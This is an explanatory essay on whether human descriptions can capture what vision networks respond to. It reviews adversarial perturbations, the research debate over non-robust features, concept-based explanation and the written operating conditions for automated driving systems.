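# Can human words describe what a vision network is sensitive to?

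## What would it mean for words to describe what a vision network responds to?

A vision network is a computer program that turns an image into an output such as "cat", "tumour" or "pedestrian ahead". Engineers supply a large set of labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the outputs mostly match the labels, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. The people who must decide where to use the network describe conditions in words, such as "night", "heavy rain" or "a child half hidden by a parked van". How well such words can describe what the network computes is an open question in interpretability, the study of how networks produce their outputs. It also matters in practice for automated driving, where a vehicle's operating conditions are specified in writing.

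Suppose a regulator approves a pedestrian detector for "daylight, dry road, urban street". A car with the detector passes two adults standing in full view on the same block. The sun is out and the road is dry. The detector finds one of them and misses the other. The approved conditions hold for both people and the network did not change between them, so some difference between the two patches of pixels must have mattered. There may be a plain word for that difference that nobody thought to include, such as "backpack", which would be easy to add to the approval. Or it may be a pattern that people do not notice and have no name for, which would be much harder to add.

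### From pixels to an output

A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels enters the network as three million numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a simple further operation, often setting negative sums to zero. The numbers a middle layer produces are the network's internal activity on that image. Researchers study this activity by splitting the network in two at a chosen layer. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, write the whole network as f = g∘h, or f(x) = g(h(x)). Here h turns the image x into internal activity, and g turns that activity into the output. For the pedestrian detector, we can treat the output as a score for each patch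 of the image, with a report of "pedestrian" whenever the score exceeds zero.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function from an image to a number. This broad definition includes average brightness, a measure of how furry something looks (their example), and the activity of any single unit in a middle layer, whether or not anyone can tell what it tracks. They model a two-label classifier as a weighted sum, b + w₁q₁(x) + w₂q₂(x) + …, whose sign decides the label. The q's are the features the classifier has learned, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. In a deep network, the q's are the activities in the last layer before the output. Training favours features that predict the labels and, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, gives a tail or a pair of ears no preference over any other feature that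 predicts them equally well.

### Sensitivity, reliance and adversarial perturbations

A network is sensitive to a pattern if changing the pattern changes the output. It relies on the pattern if the pattern also helps it predict correctly. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a toy classifier that gives a large weight to a feature that is useless on natural images.

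Suppose the pedestrian score contains the term 50·q(x), where q measures a faint pattern and stays close to zero in ordinary photographs, with or without a person in them. Editing a photograph to raise q to 0.1 adds 5 to the score, which might be enough to make the network classify a lamp post as a pedestrian. The network is sensitive to the pattern, but the pattern contributes nothing to its accuracy, so better training could remove the term without making the network less accurate. Now suppose instead that q tends to be slightly positive when there is a person and slightly negative when there isn't. The same edit has the same effect, but the term now helps the network classify ordinary photographs correctly, so a description that omits the pattern leaves out part of why the network works.

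An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, too small for people to notice, that someone has computed in order to change a network's output. The calculation uses the loss L, a number that is large when the output is wrong. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) fixes a set S of allowed changes, such as all those that shift no pixel value by more than a small amount ε. It then looks for the change δ in S that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible, where θ is the network's weights, x is the image and y is the correct label. Calculus gives the direction in which a small shift to each pixel value would raise the loss. The quickest attack moves every value by ε in that direction in one step. Each shift is tiny, but a great many of them together push the loss up. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many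 smaller steps, recalculating the directions after each one and bringing the total change back into S whenever it falls outside.

Adversarial training builds this attack into the training procedure. For each training image the procedure finds a damaging perturbation, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed version. In symbols it seeks

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

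where E is the average over images. The product is a robust model, in contrast to a standard model, which has trained on unaltered images. If the worst-case loss is small, no change within S will fool the network, but that guarantee does not extend to fog, an odd posture or anything else outside S. Engstrom and colleagues agree that such bounded pixel changes are a very small part of what a network ought to withstand.

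Perturbations matter here because they can change a network's output without changing how a person would describe the image. This shows only that the network is sensitive to a pattern. Showing that it relies on the pattern requires evidence that the pattern predicts the label on unmodified images. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature non-robust if it predicts the label on such images but a small perturbation can reverse that relationship.

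### Concepts and vocabularies

The basic unit on the human side is the concept, a property of an image that a person can recognise and name. Kůr and colleagues treat it formally as a function c from images to the numbers between 0 and 1. For "has wheels", a car seen from the side gets 1, a fish gets 0, and a bus with its wheels lost in shadow gets something in between. Every concept is therefore a feature, but most features are not concepts, because most ways of reducing an image's three million numbers to one match nothing a person could name.

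To find out whether a network's internal activity carries a concept such as "wheels", researchers collect images with and without wheels, record h(x) for each, and fit a simple formula, called a probe, that separates the two groups. A common probe is a weighted sum of the activities with a cut-off. The probe applied to h(x) is again a function from images to values between 0 and 1, so it too counts as a concept in the formal sense, and people tend to name it after the property they were looking for. The probe and the human judgement may agree on the images used to fit the probe but disagree on others, for example if the "wheels" probe actually responds to asphalt.

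A vocabulary is the set of allowed descriptions. The narrowest kind is a fixed list of attributes that experts draw up in advance. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes pedestrians by dimensions such as age, clothing colour and occlusion (how much of the person something else hides). It combines these dimensions into rules, such as being male and more than nine-tenths occluded. Ten dimensions with three values each would give 59,049 combinations, but two pedestrians with the same ten values would still have the same description, however much their pixels differed.

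A concept list can also include textures, shapes and object parts, with graded values. Its entries can come from an algorithm that searches a layer's activity for recurring patterns, which people then name. Free-form sentences can describe even more because they express relations. For example, "a person seen from behind, pushing a bicycle whose frame crosses their legs" describes how the person and the bicycle are arranged, which a list of separate entries would leave out.

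*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) disputes the view that existing words are enough. On that view, people often extend their knowledge by combining words they already have into longer descriptions, and they cannot understand what they cannot describe. The paper grants that a description may exist for any concept, "albeit a potentially long and cumbersome one". But a speaker who lacked the word "house" and had to describe a house at every mention could hardly talk about houseboats and courthouses.

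Their remedy is the widest vocabulary, ordinary language plus new words. They write mainly about language models, but the argument carries over to images, where the obvious way to define a new word is to show examples, such as forty patches that have the property and forty that don't. A useful new word has to be general enough for people to need it again, unlike a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and people have to be able to learn its meaning. New words also guard against the trouble with probes. A researcher who labels a unit "sentiment" has partly assumed that it tracks what people mean by sentiment, whereas an unfamiliar label is a reminder to check what the unit tracks.

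Long sentences and new words can describe more of what a network responds to, but they are harder to apply. Any annotator can judge whether something hides most of a pedestrian. Two annotators may disagree about whether a long sentence fits an image, and they have to learn a new word before they can use it.

### Scoring a phrase against an image

Checking descriptions by hand is slow, so researchers often use an image-text model, which scores how well a phrase matches an image. The standard example is CLIP, from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). One network, the image encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers, and a second, the text encoder, turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Training on batches of captioned images adjusts both encoders so that each image's list points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's list, and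 away from the lists for the other captions in the batch. After training, the score for any phrase and image is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

To choose between phrases, the model multiplies the cosines by a scale factor and converts them into shares that add up to one. If "a photo of a pedestrian in a dark coat" scores 0.28 on a patch and "a photo of a pedestrian in a light coat" scores 0.25, a scale factor of 100 gives shares of about 95 and 5 per cent. These shares only compare the phrases offered, and they would add up to one even if the patch showed a mailbox, so 95 per cent doesn't mean near-certainty that the coat is dark. The raw cosine isn't a safe substitute either. *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes this point for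 long texts, where a model may rank the matches correctly even though its similarity score is a poor absolute measure of fit.

CLIP is also a learned vision network, and nobody has listed its features. Gannamaneni and colleagues, who use it to label pedestrians, warn of errors on distant and heavily occluded figures, which a safety engineer would particularly want to label correctly.

### Three tests that come apart

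One criterion for a description of the pedestrian detector is faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper contrasts this with plausibility, or how convincing people find the explanation. It suggests a possible worst case in which a judge trusts a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. For images, the natural check is to change only what the description names and see whether the output changes, but it is hard to change nothing else. More generally, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on differing assumptions.

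Completeness is a property of a whole set of concepts. It is how closely the best possible rule could recover the network's output for an image from the values of those concepts alone. Kůr and colleagues measure the shortfall as that rule's average error, so the result depends on which images are included in the average.

Unlike the other two tests, failure prediction takes into account what is actually in the street. A slice is a subset of test images that share a describable property, and its error rate is the number of errors in it divided by its size. A condition predicts failure if its slice has a much higher error rate than the whole test set. Gannamaneni and colleagues point out that "all the images the network got wrong" would pass trivially without being informative. People must be able to check the condition without knowing the outcome, and to be useful, it must also predict failure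 on new images.

A toy detector shows how far these can separate. It computes two features, an upright outline and a fine texture that people do not notice, and reports a pedestrian only when both are present. The test set has 100 patches, all with an upright outline:

- 40 pedestrians with the texture, whom the detector finds
- 10 pedestrians without the texture, whom it misses
- 40 lamp posts without the texture, which it correctly ignores
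- 10 shop mannequins with the texture, which it wrongly reports

The detector gets 20 patches wrong. By coincidence, everything with the texture is on the left side of the street and everything without it is on the right. The only things in the set wearing long dark coats are twelve pedestrians, the ten the detector misses and two it finds.

| Description | Faithful? | Complete on this test set? | Predicts failure? |
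|---|---|---|---|
| Upright outline | Yes | No: all 100 patches share it, and the outputs split 50–50 | No |
| Upright outline and fine texture | Yes | Yes | No: 20% errors with the texture, 20% without |
| Left side of the street | No | Yes | No: 20% errors on each side |
| Long dark coat | No | No | Yes: 10 errors in 12 patches |

We can predict every output from which side of the street a figure is on, although moving the figure across the road would not change the output. A dark coat identifies every pedestrian the detector misses, but the detector would still miss them all if we changed the coat's colour and kept its texture. Outline and texture together accurately and fully describe the computation, but they give a mannequin and a correctly detected pedestrian the same description. Adding whether the figure is really a person would expose the errors, but that is what the detector is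 supposed to determine.

### Operating conditions in writing

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of written conditions under which an automated driving system is meant to work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on approving fully automated vehicles, defines it as the conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function", including limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road characteristics. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives nearly the same wording, from the engineering standard SAE J3016. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that may operate only within a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

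Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer sets the operating conditions and the system must be able to recognise them. The Commission lists these as rain and snow, time of day, light intensity, fog and mist, road and lane markings, road category and, where applicable, geographical area. This fixed list of attributes has the force of law, and the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches the limits of its operating conditions. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved global rules in June. According to a notification of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), the draft regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

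No item on the Commission's list describes the pedestrian, but the Commission does require the system to detect and respond appropriately to pedestrians, wheelchair users and cyclists within the ODD. It also requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria for the risk that remains there. An ODD therefore implies that failures are rare enough within its conditions. Supporting that claim requires predicting failures. If misses cluster under a condition that people can state, the manufacturer can exclude that condition or collect more training images of it. But if misses are scattered among scenes that all fit the same words, like the two adults on one block, no boundary drawn in those words will separate the hits from the misses, and the regulator can rely only on the overall error rate.

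An engineer might then accept the dark coat as a warning condition, faithful or not, but it would stop working if the vehicle moved to a city where dark coats have the texture and pale raincoats do not. The detector would miss people in pale raincoats, whom no condition covered. Faithfulness therefore matters indirectly to an ODD, because it gives engineers a reason to expect that a condition that predicted failure in one place will also predict it in places nobody has tested yet.

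## Do networks learn predictive image patterns that people cannot see?

The fine texture in the toy detector was an assumption. The main evidence that real networks learn patterns of this kind comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who were trying to explain why adversarial perturbations exist. They proposed that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, that networks learn these patterns, and that a perturbation works by reversing them. On this account, networks are sensitive to changes people cannot see partly because they rely on such patterns. Earlier work had mostly treated adversarial perturbations as flaws caused by too little training data or by the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

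### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature q, scaled so that over all images its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Ilyas and colleagues call q ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · q(x) ] ≥ ρ.

The product y · q(x) is positive whenever the sign of the feature agrees with the label, so ρ measures how strongly the two go together. Now let an attacker add any perturbation δ from the allowed set S. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

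E[ inf over δ in S of y · q(x + δ) ] ≥ γ,

where "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach on each image. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ from zero upwards, because the attack reverses its link to the label. These definitions do not mention people. Human vision comes in only through S, which researchers choose so that people will not notice the changes.

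*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a mathematical example to explain how such a feature can arise from parts that each predict the label only weakly. Suppose an "image" consists of 100 numbers. Each number is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus 0.3 if the label is +1 or minus 0.3 if the label is −1. The sign of any one number matches the label about 62 per cent of the time. If we add up all 100, the shifts total 30, but the noise partly cancels, so its standard deviation is only 10. The sum therefore has the right sign about 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who moves every number by 0.6 against the label reverses each shift, and the sum then has the wrong sign about 99.9 per cent of the time. Scaled as the definitions require, the sum has a usefulness of 0.95 before the attack and −0.95 after it.

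Tsipras and colleagues also give the image one strong number, which is always +1 or −1 and matches the label, say, 95 per cent of the time. A change of 0.6 cannot reverse its sign, so a rule that uses only this number is right 95 per cent of the time with or without an attacker. To do better, a classifier has to use the weak numbers. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99 per cent accuracy on unaltered inputs has at most 19 per cent accuracy under attack. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on unaltered inputs, so it favours the classifier that is fragile under attack.

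A change of 0.6 would be visible next to noise of size 1. But the necessary change shrinks as the number of inputs grows, because more weak shifts can add up. With three million numbers, as in a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a shift of about 0.0017 in each would give 99.9 per cent accuracy, and a change of 0.0035 in each would reverse that shift. This calculation assumes that the noise in each number is independent, which is far from true of neighbouring pixels. It therefore illustrates the mechanism but gives little indication of the size of the effect in real photographs.

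### Filtering the training images

Ilyas and colleagues used two collections of real photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, frog and truck. Restricted ImageNet has larger photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, turtle and insect. Nobody can list the features in these images and delete the fragile ones, so the researchers used trained networks as filters.

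Their first experiment builds what they call a "robustified" training set:

1. Train a robust model on the original images.
2. Take a training image x, say a frog, and record h(x), the robust model's activity in the last layer before the output.
3. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class. Suppose it is a truck.
4. Adjust the truck's pixels over 1,000 small steps to bring the robust model's activity as close as possible to h(x).
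5. Add the result to the new training set with the label "frog".

Whatever the robust model responds to should now match the frog. Whatever it ignores is left over from the truck, and because the starting image was random, the leftovers do not predict the label. The researchers then trained a standard model on the new set and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard model as the filter. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

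| Training | Unaltered test images | Perturbations up to 0.25 | Perturbations up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images filtered by a robust model | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images filtered by a standard model | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The size of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by about 2 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

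After standard training on the robustified images, a network resisted almost half of the smaller attacks, while one trained the same way on the original images resisted almost none. The vulnerability therefore depends on the images as well as the training method. A control network was trained on images filtered by a standard model. Such images tend to look like the random image they started from, so the network learned from pictures such as a truck labelled "frog", yet it still classified 87.7 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly.

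A later test found little of the robustness shown in the third row. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with attacks that could change every pixel value by up to 8/255. A network with adversarial training classified 61.6 per cent of images correctly, but one trained on robustified images managed only 2.0 per cent and had learned non-robust features again. The researchers' explanation is that a robust model's features can be combinations of many non-robust ones, so matching the robust model's activity does not force a new network to compute it in the same robust way. The filter therefore doesn't separate the two kinds of feature cleanly, and the claim about invisible patterns depends mainly on a second experiment.

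### Training on labels that look wrong

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target label for each training image. They used projected gradient descent to find a perturbation, no larger than 0.5 on CIFAR-10, that made a standard model assign that label to the image. They then added the perturbed image to a new training set under the target label, so a picture that anyone would call a cat might be labeled "deer". Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

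They made two versions of the set. In one, they drew each target label at random. In the other, they moved every label one place along a fixed list, so that all cats became "deer", all deer became "dogs", and so on. The test accuracies were:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

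Under fixed relabelling, the new network never saw a correctly labelled image, yet it named 43.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Only the perturbations in the training images linked the label "deer" to anything found in real photographs of deer. Engstrom and colleagues point out that if the perturbations had exploited only features that are useless on natural images, a network that learned from them would have failed on natural images too.

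Fixed relabelling is the stronger test because it makes the visible features indicate the wrong class. Engstrom and colleagues explain this with a single visible feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can move it by 0.1. With random labels, half the images labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages zero before the attack. The attack moves that average to +0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog". A new network could learn this weak association and do well on ordinary photographs without using any invisible pattern. With fixed labels, every cat is labelled "dog", and the feature is still +0.9 for cats after the attack. A network that relied on the feature would learn to call cats dogs and would get ordinary photographs wrong.

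As a control for this reasoning, Ilyas and colleagues also used a robust model to compute the perturbations. A network trained on that version of the fixed set got only 5.8 per cent of the true test labels right. When they moved the test labels one place along the list, it got 65.5 per cent right, which shows that it had learned the visible classes under the wrong names. With perturbations from a standard model, the figures were 43.7 per cent on the true labels and 16.2 per cent on the shifted ones.

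The patterns are also not specific to one network. Five network designs learned from the fixed set, and the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by perturbations computed for the original model. Networks trained on the relabelled sets scored well above chance on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of test images, with 44 per cent for fixed relabelling and 55 per cent for random. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same procedure to medical scans and slides.

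The evidence that people cannot see the patterns is more indirect, because Ilyas and colleagues did not test human viewers. Instead, they limited the size of the perturbations and printed sample images that look the same as the originals beside them.

### From invisible patterns to explanations

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as models rely on non-robust features, "we cannot expect to have model explanations that are both human ...". They particularly criticise methods that adjust explanations to look sensible to people, because these methods hide features that the network actually uses. They propose changing the training instead, so that the network depends on features people recognise.

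The relabelling results show that a person looking at the images would miss the patterns, but not that words cannot describe them. People have to understand an explanation, but they need not be able to see what it describes. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the non-robust feature is exactly "the sum of the hundred weak numbers". Nobody could judge its value by eye, but anyone could understand the description and compute it. Whether words could describe the patterns in the relabelling experiments depends on what those patterns are, which is disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), for instance, attributes adversarial examples to the overlap of features inside the network. How much this matters for describing a normally trained network depends on how heavily it relies on the patterns.

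### Leaked and contaminated features

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, with replies from its authors. One comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), addressed the worry about random relabelling by testing how much of the accuracy visible features could explain. Goh took ten features from a robust classifier that computes a weighted sum of pixel values for each class. This classifier was simple enough that he could prove the features robust. He then trained a new classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images, using only those ten features.

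With random relabelling, this classifier got 23.5 per cent of the ordinary test images right, compared with the 88 per cent Goh gives for the full network. With fixed relabelling it got 6.81 per cent, compared with 44. His 44 matches the paper's CIFAR-10 result, but the paper's CIFAR-10 figure for random relabelling is 63.3 per cent, and his 88 is close to its figure for restricted ImageNet. Whether the full network's score is taken as 88 or 63.3, visible features account for a fair part of the random result, and Goh notes that more complex robust features might account for more. His classifier gives no such evidence for fixed relabelling, where it did worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that concern about robust features was one of their main reasons for making the fixed set. Goh thought it plausible that most of the accuracy on that set comes from non-robust features.

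Goh's other objection concerns the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs two features that meet it. The first comes from real images of trucks and frogs. None of the simple pixel patterns Goh examined was both useful and fragile, but the sum of many weak, fragile ones was, much as in the example with 100 numbers. The second feature mixes a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one.

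For example, suppose a visible feature r has a usefulness of 0.9, and an attacker can move it by at most 0.1. Another feature u, unrelated to r, has a usefulness of zero, and the attacker can move it by 5. Their scaled sum, (r + u)/√2, has a usefulness of about 0.64, which falls to about −3 under attack. The sum therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although everything predictive in it comes from r. A network that had learned only such sums would be easy to fool without relying on any invisible pattern.

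Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows this, but replied that the fixed relabelling experiment rules it out as an explanation of their results. If the fragile features were all such mixtures, a perturbation would reverse only u, the useless part, while r would still indicate the original class. The new network would learn to associate cat-like images with the label "deer" and would fail on ordinary photographs. Because the networks did not fail, at least some of the fragile features must be predictive in their own right. The experiment is therefore a better test for such patterns than the definition. Goh described finding a definition that separates the two cases as an open problem.

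### Perturbations that carry no useful pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without touching any predictive pattern. He trained one network as the target and ten more of the same design from different random starting weights. His attack searches for a perturbation that makes the target choose the wrong label t while the other ten keep the correct label y. In symbols, it minimises

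L(target, x + δ, t) + average over the ten of L(other network, x + δ, y).

A perturbation that altered a pattern all such networks learn would tend to mislead the other ten too, so the second term would penalise it. What is left should be specific to the target.

When the change to each pixel value was limited, perturbations made by ordinary projected gradient descent fooled the target network 99.6 per cent of the time and a freshly trained network 52.1 per cent of the time. Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the target 98.6 per cent of the time but the fresh network only 0.8 per cent. He then repeated the fixed relabelling experiment with them. The network trained on the relabelled images predicted the true label 2.5 per cent of the time and the shifted label 75.9 per cent, so it had learned the visible classes under the wrong names and nothing useful from the perturbations.

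He also built a task with no obvious non-robust features. Every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple rule can tell the two kinds of image apart even if an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But after a network had trained on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a shift of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. To fit a white image labelled "black" among many white images labelled "white", the network's output has to change sharply over very small distances. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

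Engstrom and colleagues welcomed both results. They wrote that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, so fixing flaws in the networks will not get rid of the problem. They also saw support for their view in the finding that perturbations which fail to fool other networks are also useless for training them.

Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous because every collection of images satisfies it. For any robust feature, one can define a new feature that has the same value on all real photographs and the opposite value on slightly altered copies that never occur in the data. The new feature is exactly as useful as the old one, but it is non-robust. The reply to Nakkiran does not address this objection. It is a fair criticism of the formulas, but it weakens the relabelling experiment less, since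 there a network has to find patterns in one set of images and then use them successfully on another.

### Learning from another network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned what the new network was learning from. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 only briefly, to 63.1 per cent accuracy on the test images, and used it to label the 50,000 training images. He kept only the 18,768 photographs it had labelled incorrectly, leaving the images unaltered and the wrong labels in place. A new network trained on these alone classified 49.7 per cent of the ordinary test images correctly.

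This experiment used no perturbations. Wallace argues that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, so the new network partly reconstructs the old one, which is called distillation. He got the same effect with images from an unrelated task. A network that had learned to read handwritten digits assigned digits to pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be an "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels, then read 91 per cent of real digits correctly. In a small two-dimensional example, Wallace gave the original points random labels, so there was no real pattern to learn. A network trained on adversarial versions of the points still recovered the original labels of 23 of the 32.

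Engstrom and colleagues largely accepted the description but disputed what follows from it. A new network could learn from an old one with a different design, so it could not be copying the old one's weights and must be acquiring similar features, as they had claimed. Distilling those features produces good results on new images only if the features are useful there. In Wallace's experiment, they suggested, the briefly trained network might have called a horse on grass a "frog" because it associated green backgrounds with frogs, and a second network could learn that association from the mistake. They also argued that matching labels alone are not enough, because the labels on Nakkiran's perturbed images also matched the original network's outputs, but a network trained on those images learned nothing useful about the true classes.

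Wallace's results show that a network can learn from wrong labels using visible features, such as a green background. The case for invisible patterns rests on both the wrong labels and the limit on the perturbation. Under fixed relabelling, everything a person can see in the image points to the original class, so the information about the new label has to be in the small change. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* proves, for a simplified network with two layers and a very large number of units, that the perturbations contain enough information about the classes for a second network to generalise from them, whatever the distribution of the data. The second network's predictions then match those of a network trained on correctly labelled, unaltered images.

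### Other ways of training

All of these networks learned from labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether the same patterns are useful to networks that learn without labels. They trained networks by three methods: contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar internal activity to altered copies of the same picture; masked-image modelling, in which it fills in missing patches; and diffusion, in which it removes added noise. The training images were versions of CIFAR-10, one filtered by a robust model and one by a standard model, as in the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. They then fitted a simple classifier to the networks' internal activity and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with the original images.

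The lowest ratio across the three methods and ordinary labelled training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. Perturbations computed for a network trained in one way also had little effect on networks trained in another, even when the networks had the same design. The other methods had their own fragile patterns. Training images built from the non-robust features of a contrastive network gave 60.0 per cent accuracy under contrastive learning but only 18.7 per cent under labelled training. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts" and that a truly useful feature should work under all the methods.

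That standard is demanding, and for some purposes it is the wrong one. If a company trains a pedestrian detector on labelled images, any pattern the detector uses to find pedestrians matters to its safety, whether or not a network trained to fill in missing patches would have learned it. The low ratios may also partly reflect how the images were made. Most of what is visible in a non-robust image comes from an unrelated photograph, so training a network to fill in missing patches strongly rewards learning about that photograph and does little to reward learning about the faint pattern on top of it.

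Still, the result suggests that the invisible patterns a network learns from a collection of images depend a good deal on how it was trained. Capable networks can learn different patterns from the same images, so a description of one network's fragile features might be of little use for another.

### How much of normal prediction depends on them?

Crawford and colleagues propose a way to tell features from bugs. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and average the copies' outputs. If a perturbation changes this average about as much as swapping the image for one from the target class would, they infer that the perturbation has altered patterns in the data. If the average hardly changes, they call the perturbation an "adversarial bug", a weakness of one particular network.

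They first confirmed the earlier results. Training on relabelled images gave 62.0 per cent accuracy with random labels and 33.4 per cent with fixed labels. When they built the same sets from perturbations designed not to affect the copies, accuracy fell to 11.3 and 7.8 per cent, about the level of guessing. They also applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes common in training to both kinds of image. Ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95.1 per cent of the time, but 85.7 per cent of the images with bug-like perturbations returned to the correct label.

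Ordinary attacks produced both kinds, in proportions that depended on the attack's strength. With changes of up to 1/255 to each pixel value, 64.3 per cent of the successful attacks on a standard model left the copies' average output nearly unchanged, by the loosest of the three thresholds Crawford and colleagues used. The share fell to 39.6 per cent at 3/255 and 0.2 per cent at 8/255. The researchers expect no sharp boundary between the two kinds. Their measure assumes that whatever several copies of a network have in common comes from the data. That assumption is less safe when repeated training runs produce very different networks.

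These percentages come from attacks. Neither they nor the 43.7 per cent from fixed relabelling measures how often a network uses invisible patterns when it classifies an ordinary photograph. The relabelling experiment made the visible and invisible features indicate different labels, whereas in normal training they indicate the same one. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the experiment does measure which kind of feature a network relies on more, since the network agreed with the true labels far more often than with the shifted ones. But the result reversed when Nakkiran ran the experiment with ordinary projected gradient descent and a limit on each pixel's change. The network then agreed with the true labels 23.7 per cent of the time and with the shifted ones 40.4 per cent. With a limit on the total change instead, agreement was slightly higher for the true labels, at 33.2 per cent against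 27.3.

The accuracies in the filtering experiment show why the share is hard to infer. A robust model, whose training discourages the use of fragile features, gets 90.8 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images right. A network trained on images whose visible content mostly came from some other photograph gets 87.7 per cent right. Either kind of feature would therefore probably have been enough for most test images, so we can't tell from a standard model's correct answer which kind it used.

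There is good evidence that some patterns people cannot see predict the labels of ordinary photographs, and that networks can learn these patterns even when everything visible suggests a different label. An invisible pattern could explain why the pedestrian detector found one adult and missed the other, but only tests on ordinary street images could establish that it does.

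## Do these patterns matter on ordinary images that nobody has tampered with?

Invisible patterns might affect a network's output even on photographs that nobody has altered. They could help the network answer correctly, in which case some correct answers might disappear when rain or a new camera removes the pattern. They could also cause errors that nobody would expect from looking at the scene. If the patterns affected outputs only under attack, the people who write operating conditions could mostly ignore them. Engineers could treat attacks as a security problem and protect the camera and its data, and the approval for "daylight, dry road, urban street" would describe what the detector does the rest of the time.

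### Learning from fine detail alone

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) gave early evidence, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, that unaltered photographs contain a lot of information people overlook. We can write any image as a sum of waves of brightness. Slow waves, with few cycles across the image, carry broad areas of light and dark, while fast waves carry fine detail. Yin and colleagues removed all but the fastest waves from the photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. To people, the results look like plain grey rectangles. A network trained and tested on them still chose the right class about half the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

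The images were not perturbed, so this result supports the claim of Ilyas and colleagues that photographs contain useful patterns people don't notice. But the network had nothing else to learn from, so the result doesn't show whether a normally trained network uses such patterns. The relabelling experiments have the same limitation. The detail is also invisible only because it is faint. Stretching the contrast of a grey rectangle makes the detail easy to see, and some of it may be something with an ordinary name, such as the edge of a wing.

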